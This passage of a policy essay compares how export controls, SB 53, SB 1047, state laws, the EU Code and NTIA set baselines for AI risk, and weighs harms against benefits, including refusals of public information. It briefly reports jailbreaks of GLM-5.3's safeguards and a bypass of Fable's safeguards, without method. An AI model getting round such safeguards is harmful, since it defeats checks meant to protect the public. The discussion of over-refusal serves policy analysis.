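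An exporter can submit evidence such as catalogues, manuals, photographs and eyewitness statements, and BIS then gathers its own. If the item passes, the Secretary of Commerce lifts the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse the licence. The President can keep the control despite the finding, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the foreign supply. Most competitor clauses in AI companies' policies contain no similar duty to make the dangerous alternative less available, although Anthropic's old clause required the company to press for regulation.

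An exporter who has been refused a licence can challenge that refusal on the grounds of foreign availability. A successful challenge covers only the items, countries and quantities in the claim. Under the rules, this route is not meant to be used to supply a country gradually with enough of an item to defeat the control.

In July 2014 SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip factories, asked BIS to assess its claim that China could already get comparable plasma etching machines from Chinese makers. Manufacturers use these machines to make chips for products ranging from flash memory to radar. BIS opened an assessment in September, consulted other agencies and exporters, and visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. In February 2015 BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the Chinese machines met all four elements.

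The control stayed in place at first. BIS proposed removing it from the list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. In May, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) allowed some exports of the machines and the related software and technology without a licence, under an exception for civil buyers.

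Two of the elements would work differently for AI. Anyone can copy downloaded weights, so a single open-weight model is available in unlimited quantity. Comparable quality would be much harder to judge, because two models can perform equally well at one step of an attack and very differently at another. The pace of assessment would also be a problem. BIS took five months from opening the etching assessment to publishing the result, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to match Mythos Preview at browser exploits.

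Congress has weakened the rule over time. Under the export law as amended in 1988, the government could not maintain unilateral national security controls if foreign availability existed, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The current statute, which dates from 2018 and appears in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), says unilateral controls are generally "less effective" when items are widely available abroad and should be limited to protecting specific national interests. It still requires a process for assessing foreign availability and "a mechanism to address that disparity", but does not say that the mechanism must be to lift the control. BIS's procedure, which still cites the older law, does provide for lifting controls.

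The baseline in export control changes over time, because BIS looks at what foreign suppliers currently offer. BIS does not count American suppliers, whom the government can control directly. A Chinese open-weight model could therefore count as an alternative to an American AI model, but a model from another American company could not.

### SB 53 and information that is already public

*California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

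A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

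The definition excludes risk from information in a model's answers if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. That covers nearly all modern chatbots, whatever their size and whether or not their weights are public. The exclusion therefore applies if a textbook gives the same dangerous answer, but not if only a rival's chatbot does.

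The baseline is therefore pre-AI in most respects, but it has no cutoff date, so new books, databases and web pages join it as they appear. The wording doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer also joins it once somebody posts that answer on a public forum. On a literal reading, the forum is a source other than a foundation model, so a dangerous answer could fall outside the definition once a user had published it. A court might instead treat the chatbot as the real source.

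The exclusion also covers only information, not help with using it. Coaching a user through a problem could be "expert-level assistance" even if each fact in it is public. A written answer that combines public facts from twenty papers is harder to classify, because the combination may not be public "in a substantially similar form", and the law doesn't define that phrase.

The exclusion matters less for cyberattacks. If a model writes an exploit and a human hacker uses it, the attack has human oversight, so it generally falls outside the cyber part of the definition even if no one had published the exploit. If the model carries out an attack on its own, the harm comes from the model's actions, so the exclusion would not obviously apply even if someone had already published a description of the same attack.

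The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. There is still a good case for the exclusion, because without it a developer might have to report that its model can repeat the contents of a chemistry textbook. But SB 53 has no procedure like BIS's for testing a claim of availability. The developer initially decides whether a public source is similar enough, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

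A developer might also bring other models back into the comparison by arguing that its own model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attacker could have used a rival's model instead. The law doesn't define that phrase either. The argument looks weak, since a model that an attacker used can contribute to the harm even if another would have worked just as well. Developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires them to describe how they do so but does not prescribe a baseline, so a company could publish thresholds based on a moving baseline.

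### The vetoed SB 1047

A year earlier the California legislature had passed a much stronger bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It also excluded harm from public information, but described that information differently, as "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person from sources other than a covered model" or a derivative of one.

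At first, a covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one made by extensively retraining such a model. Every smaller or cheaper model was therefore a permissible source, so a developer could have claimed the exclusion if an open-weight model that cost $20 million to train gave the same answer. As training became cheaper, more capable models would have stayed under the limit, and the baseline would have risen. SB 53 prevented this by ruling out all foundation models as sources.

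SB 1047 was stricter in another respect, because it exempted information only if an ordinary person could reach it. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, objected to the common claim that the bill exempted anything already public, since a developer could still have been liable for public information that an ordinary person could not reasonably get. SB 53 dropped the ordinary-person requirement, so information available only from an obscure public source may now be exempt.

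Neither test shows whether the attacker could have used the source. An ordinary person can download a specialist paper without understanding it. A court might have read "reasonably accessible" to require some understanding, but the bill's wording is about access.

The exclusion would also have had larger consequences in SB 1047. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, so the exclusion could have determined whether a release was lawful. Under SB 53, the exclusion mainly affects what a company has to assess and disclose. SB 1047 also covered precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so public information about software flaws was much more relevant to it than to SB 53.

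### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both contain the exclusion in California's later form. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the exclusions in all three laws as the same. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the wording about "a source other than a foundation model" exactly.

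Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may see unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor could therefore notice if a developer had left out a risk on the grounds that the information was already public. But the bill includes no method for testing such a claim, and no equivalent of BIS's visit to the Chinese factory.

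### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter describes weapons risk partly as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. This implies a comparison, but the chapter gives no baseline and does not exclude public information.

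The Code instead uses comparisons to decide how much work a developer must do. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk.

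A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's chapter appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its risk judged acceptable. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. A developer usually has this knowledge of its own models but rarely of a rival's closed model.

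This is almost the reverse of a competitor clause such as OpenAI's. Under the Code, a reference model's risk must be acceptable, so a rival's dangerous and poorly guarded model could not be used as one. The baseline still moves as new models qualify, so negligible increases in risk could add up. The acceptability requirement limits this drift if developers judge acceptability by the total risk.

The Code's rule on theft does allow a dangerous model as the baseline. Developers must protect a model's weights from theft unless it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, whether or not that downloadable model is safe. The reasoning resembles that behind Google DeepMind's security clause, but a model that only equals the best open-weight model is not exempt.

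"Inferior" is easy to apply when one model is worse at everything, but a closed model could be worse than GLM-5.3 at browser exploits and better at long attacks. A thief could then use both models, so the exception makes sense only if the stolen model adds nothing important to the open one.

### NTIA's report and what followed

NTIA's July 2024 report was the first from the US government to make marginal risk the official test for open-weight models. Its three conditions combine several baselines, and a risk counts only if it exceeds all of them. A comparable closed model, a search engine or an earlier open-weight release could each keep a risk from counting. This makes the test lenient towards open models, and more lenient each time another capable model comes out.

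In a nonbinding report, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to weights.

In January 2025 BIS turned a similar comparison into a binding rule. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The controlled group would have shrunk each time somebody released a stronger open-weight model. Unlike the older foreign availability procedure, the comparison needed no petition or factory visit, and the open-weight model could be American.

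The rule never took full effect. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in May BIS announced that it would rescind the export rule and not enforce it. The AI Action Plan that the White House published that July encouraged open-weight models, but also assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced AI systems for national security risks. CAISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, which is some of the evidence NTIA had wanted, but the results don't by themselves trigger any restriction.

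### One answer under each rule

Suppose an American company's closed model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, gives a user a written answer that solves an expert-level problem in making a known chemical weapon. The possible harm is large enough to meet every law's threshold. The same answer is available from one other source, which differs between two cases. In the first case, the source is a small open-weight model that a Chinese company trained for $20 million and that anyone can easily download and run. In the second, it is a paper archive in one distant city, open to anyone who makes an appointment.

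| Rule | Other source is the small open-weight model | Other source is the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Export control on the company's weights | Possible ground for lifting the control | Control stays |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Risk counts | Risk excluded |
| SB 1047 | Risk excluded | Risk probably counts |
| EU Code | Risk counts | Risk counts |
| NTIA's test, if the company released the weights | Risk not marginal | Depends on whether attackers would use the archive |

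The answer alone would not be enough for export control, because BIS compares whole items. If the company's model is much better than the Chinese one at other tasks with military uses, the two are not of comparable quality and the control stays. An archive is not a comparable item. Under the EU Code, the company could use the Chinese model to avoid an outside evaluation only if that model qualified as a safe reference, and the company would still have to protect its weights unless its own model was inferior to an open-weight one.

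SB 53 and SB 1047 lead to opposite results in both cases. SB 1047's results are closer to the difference that this company's model makes, because a would-be attacker could download the small model right away but would probably never visit the archive. SB 53 treats the archive as if it were as useful as a website, which understates the risk from the company's model. In the first case, though, SB 53 keeps the answer in every developer's risk assessment, an advantage that a comparison for one company misses. If every developer could cite another's model, the answer could spread through the whole industry without appearing in any assessment.

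The outcome for the archive under the state laws would change if the user came back with a description of a failed attempt and the model worked out the mistake, which no document in the archive could do. The public papers might still excuse the model's first answer under SB 53, but they would be a weak excuse for its diagnosis of the failed attempt.

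## Whether harms and benefits are held to the same test

Benefits, like harms, should be compared with what would have happened anyway. If an attacker could have found a fact with a search engine, so could a student. Some people make this comparison only for harms, which they discount because attackers have Google, and count every benefit in full. Others make it only for benefits, which they dismiss because experts and textbooks already exist, and count every harm in full.

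A mild version of the first inconsistency appears in the 2024 paper that introduced the six-step framework. Kapoor and colleagues compared the misuse of open models with that of closed models and "pre-existing technologies, such as web search on the internet". They also listed benefits, including faster science, more innovation and less concentrated markets, but for these they mainly compared open models with closed ones. They didn't ask how much of the science people could have done with older tools. They did include caveats, such as that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and they called for evidence to test the benefits. A reader who remembered the list but forgot the caveats would compare only the added harms of open models with nearly all of their benefits, including some that older tools might have provided.

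A reader who accepts two separate remarks at face value could make the opposite mistake, discounting the benefits of Mythos but not the harms. Wiblin, quoted by Lambert, warned that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers "can already find many of the bugs" that Mythos finds. Neither remark is inconsistent by itself, and Wiblin was not dismissing the benefits. But someone who uses the second remark to discount Mythos's value to defenders has to discount the predicted disaster too, since skilled attackers can also find many of those bugs without Mythos.

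### Subtracting the same baseline from both

The consistent test compares both harms and benefits with the same world without the release:

*Net effect = (benefits with the release − benefits without it) − (harms with the release − harms without it)*

That world must have the same date and the same rival models in both calculations. The amounts subtracted can still differ, because attackers and honest users may use the same alternatives differently.

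The table compares two invented releases, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits with the release | 100 | 50 |
| Benefits without it | 90 | 20 |
| Harms with the release | 60 | 100 |
| Harms without it | 40 | 90 |
| All benefits − added harms | +80 | +40 |
| Added benefits − all harms | −50 | −70 |
| All benefits − all harms | +40 | −50 |
| **Added benefits − added harms** | **−10** | **+20** |

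Counting all the benefits but only the added harms makes Release A look good, although it leaves the world $10 million a year worse off. Counting all the harms but only the added benefits makes Release B look bad, although it does $20 million more good than harm. Each of these inconsistent methods gives the same verdict on both releases. Counting all the harms and all the benefits treats them the same way, but here it gets both releases wrong.

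### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The company compared the genes to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit DNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

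AI agents searched for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software can search gene databases for features specified in advance, but noticing something unexpected still takes an expert. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call this a bottleneck because the databases grow much faster than experts can read them. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

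Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and says his group identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published its findings, but it had shared drafts with Claude, and Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

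How much benefit the search added depends on what biologists would have known without it, and when, not on whether Anthropic deserves the credit. Mestre's group had already drafted a manuscript, so they would probably have published the finding eventually. If that would have taken another year, the search made the finding public a year earlier, just as a model released six months before its rival adds six months of harm.

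Some specialists knew about the systems before publication. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." That further reduces the benefit of the search, but not to zero, because biologists outside that circle could not use a result they had never seen. The search added something even though one group in Copenhagen already had the answer, just as a model would clearly add risk if it revealed to everyone a dangerous method that one laboratory had kept to itself.

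The choice of baseline also affects how much credit AI gets for Mestre's own progress. He had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and said that he had "completely switched" his way of doing science. Without AI, his group might have taken longer to find the repeats, so a pre-AI baseline would credit AI with some of the group's work as well as with Anthropic's search.

The value of the finding is still unknown because nobody has established what the enzymes do. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that the results don't demonstrate gene editing. Even a working tool would face other obstacles before it helped a patient. Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic, a co-author of the preprint, told Tech Brew (2025) that even successful drug-design tools leave another "90 steps" before a drug reaches the market.

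The method may matter more than this enzyme, because biologists could use it on gene families that nobody is studying. One overlap with one group doesn't show how often the agents would find things that specialists already know. A better test would be to run many such searches and ask specialists which findings were new to them.

Some benefit claims come with a usable baseline. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw data on chemical compounds. Claude returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, with a purity figure of 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. The laboratory still had to take the measurements, and the customer would have learned the purity anyway, so the benefit is the time and expertise saved on the analysis.

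### More code, few more releases

Software is one of the few fields where researchers have followed the benefits of AI through to the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, which kept people who were already using AI privately out of the comparison group.

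They tracked three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved code changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

A company that advertised the 180 per cent would overstate the benefit to software users. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

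Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code before release. They summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25, which is close to zero.

For a simple version of one stage of production, suppose that code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1:

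*Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Output also starts at 1. If code increases to 2.8 times its original level, as commits did, and effort stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but the calculation illustrates why better coding tools may soon stop helping unless something also speeds up the human work.

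Similarly, a criminal group that can write nearly three times as much attack code won't necessarily have three times as many victims. But we can't assume the 30 per cent figure applies to crime, because criminals can skip some of the stages that slow down legitimate releases, such as writing documentation and supporting customers.

Comparing a new AI tool with existing ones, rather than with no AI, lowers the estimate of its benefits as well as its harms. Autocomplete and the agents that work alongside people had already raised commits by 140 per cent, to 2.4 times the original level. Agents working alone raised them to 2.8 times the original level, a further increase of about 17 per cent. A developer who measured a new agent's risks against last year's models, but its benefits against programmers without AI, would count only the harm the agent added while crediting it with the benefits of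 earlier tools.

The developers in the study chose whether to use AI, so the researchers had to rely on matching rather than random assignment. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for their own use, so the 30 per cent estimate is too low if much of the benefit is in that software.

### When different treatment is justified

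The same test can discount harms and benefits by different percentages. Honest users can ask colleagues, hire a consultant or write to the manufacturer. An attacker who has to keep a plan secret can do few of these things, so the same model may add more for the attacker than for an honest user.

Honest users sometimes have worse alternatives than attackers do. In June 2026, after Amazon told the White House about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the US government put Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models entirely because the rule was so complicated to follow, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how this raised concern about relying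 on American AI. A law-abiding company loses access to a closed model in this way, while a criminal might try to regain it with somebody else's account. An open-weight model is worth more to the company because nobody can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded.

Legitimate users may also already have the other skills and resources needed to benefit from an AI skill. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at one step of a biology project from 50 per cent to 100. In a good laboratory where all the other steps together succeed 80 per cent of the time, the overall chance rises by 40 percentage points. For a novice whose other steps together succeed 1 per cent of the time, it rises by half a point. So even if a lack of laboratory skill limits the harm novices can do, trained scientists may still benefit greatly. That limit is much less reassuring for a state weapons programme, which has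 laboratories too.

Substitutes and complements change the amounts in the calculation. A rare catastrophe can also justify giving some amounts more weight. Suppose a release gives a million people an added benefit of $150 each a year, or $150 million in total. It also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. On average, the release does $50 million more good than harm. But if the true chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is $200 million, and the release does $50 million more harm than good. A company can survey its users about the benefit, but nobody can measure a probability that small to within a factor of two.

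The people who gain $150 may also not be the ones who would die in the disaster, and a society may reasonably give up more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from. These reasons justify giving the added harm extra weight, but not skipping the subtraction. The Frontier Model Forum lists heightened marginal risk and severity as separate features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. It says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public discussion.

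When harm is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even if releasing now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose an open-weight model would bring $10 million of added benefits a month for five years, or $600 million in total, but has a 20 per cent chance of also enabling $1 billion of added harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 600 − 200 = $400 million. If six months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and release it only if it is safe. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 540 = $432 million. It costs $60 million in benefits if the model is safe, but prevents the release of a dangerous model that could not be withdrawn.

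The case for waiting depends on the tests being informative and on nobody else releasing a similar model in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent harm. If the model would have sped up the development of a treatment, a six-month delay would mean that some patients die before the treatment reaches them.

### What open models add for defenders and attackers

Computer security is a hard case because attackers and defenders often want the same help. Anyone who finds a flaw can fix it or exploit it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the release of GLM-5.3 "lent both sides credibility" in the dispute over open models.

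Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and acknowledged that it can also benefit defenders. The tests show how easily an attacker can get past the model's safeguards, but a model that rarely refuses is also convenient for defenders, because a request to test one's own system can look much like a request to attack someone else's.

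OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable models for this work. How much an open model adds for defenders therefore depends on whether they have that access, just as how much it adds for attackers depends on what they can already do.

| Group | Best alternative without the open model | What the open model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders in a restricted programme | A leading closed model | Little, apart from privacy and perhaps a lower price |
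| Defenders outside such programmes | Ordinary closed models, scanners and consultants | Better searches for flaws and fewer refusals |
| Skilled attackers | Their own staff, and closed models they can trick | Faster exploits, with no company watching |
| Unskilled attackers | Scams, stolen passwords and ready-made tools | Help with exploits, if they can run the rest of the attack |

Defenders outside the programmes can run an open model on their own computers, so they don't have to send confidential code to another company. An article on the website TraeAI describes GLM-5.3 as a cheaper way for companies to look for weaknesses in their systems. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, already cost about half as much to run as comparable closed models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The lower price also reduces attackers' costs, so it counts as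 a harm as well as a benefit.

The number of flaws that defenders find is a gross figure, like the number of commits. Fixing a flaw prevents damage only if attackers would otherwise have used it:

*Benefit of a repair = chance that attackers would have used the flaw × damage they would have done*

Suppose defenders repair 100 flaws, each of which could have led to $2 million of damage, but attackers would have used only three of them. The benefit is $6 million, not $200 million. Project Glasswing's count of flaws needs the same discount, and so does an attacker's collection of exploits, since unused exploits harm nobody.

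Defenders also need people to check and fix what a model reports. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a paper on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, in which people went through 759 program crashes by hand and confirmed only nine new flaws. A large software company can pay for that work, but a small charity probably can't. Organisations outside the restricted programmes may therefore gain less from an open model than the difference in access suggests. They can still benefit if somebody else uses the model to fix software they also use.

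An attacker has to sort through the same crashes but can stop at the first one that works. Attackers then face different bottlenecks, such as reaching victims and turning access into money. Many don't need new flaws. TrustedSec, a security company, argues that stolen passwords, phishing and unfixed known weaknesses are still the bigger problem for most organisations. If that is right, a model that finds new flaws helps both attackers and those organisations less than its benchmark scores suggest.

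Lambert was closer to the view that open models "are providing balance" between attackers and defenders. Both groups benefit, but not necessarily equally. Lawfare columnists have suggested that the government investigate how many new flaws each model uncovers, how serious they are, whether companies are repairing them, and what older and open-weight models can already find. The last two questions are the most useful for the net test, because their answers would show how many of the flaws found get fixed and how many would have been found anyway. Until someone answers those questions, neither side can show that an open model like GLM-5.3 has done more good than harm, or the reverse.

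For the first weeks after a release, it is probably safer to assume that attackers gain more, because one person can use a working exploit at once, while a fix protects people only after they install it. Over several years defenders may gain more, since a fixed flaw stays fixed and developers can check new code before they publish it. The balance also depends on whether new code adds flaws faster than defenders remove them.

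Restrictions on closed models should also be judged by applying the same test to attackers and defenders. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer think it is possible to confine powerful hacking skills to well-meaning users. If attackers can download an open model as good as the restricted one, so can defenders, and the restriction has little effect on either group. It does more damage when the open model is a good substitute for attackers but a poor one for defenders, for instance because a hospital's rules forbid it from using Chinese software.

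### Refusing to give public information

The two inconsistencies are easiest to see when a model refuses to repeat a fact found in every textbook. A critic may call the refusal pointless because anyone can look the fact up, but also say that it deprives students of essential knowledge. A defender may say that the refusal does students no harm because they can look the fact up, but also that it keeps the fact from terrorists. Each considers only one group's ability to look the fact up. If a search engine is a good substitute for everyone, the refusal prevents very little harm and withholds very little benefit.

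Small losses can still add up if honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people ask a question that the model refuses to answer, and each spends five minutes finding the answer elsewhere. That is about 83,000 hours, or roughly $1.7 million if an hour is worth $20. Suppose ten attackers ask the same question, and a successful attack would do $100 million of damage. The refusal breaks even only if it lowers each attacker's chance of success by about 0.17 percentage points. Five minutes of searching is unlikely to lower a serious attacker's chances that much, although it might discourage someone acting on impulse.

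Users lose less if a weaker model answers them than if they are refused. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes tests in which, when the safeguards on the company's Fable models intervened, Claude Opus 4.8 usually completed the cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 the biology tasks. Anthropic says this probably lowered the Fable models' scores. The weaker model would usually do just as well on a textbook fact, so neither the student nor the attacker would lose anything, but both would get worse help with a difficult problem.

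Astral Codex Ten takes the speed with which Claude Fable "seizes up" as a sign of how worried Anthropic is about bioterrorism. A broad refusal may be defensible if the developer can't reliably tell a textbook question from the start of an attempt to get dangerous coaching. But then the developer should justify the refusal by the coaching it prevents, and count the honest questions it blocks as a harm. If the model can tell the two apart, it can answer the textbook question and refuse to help when the user comes back with a failed experiment. That would still deny some honest researchers real help, since an attacker's failed experiment can look just like theirs.
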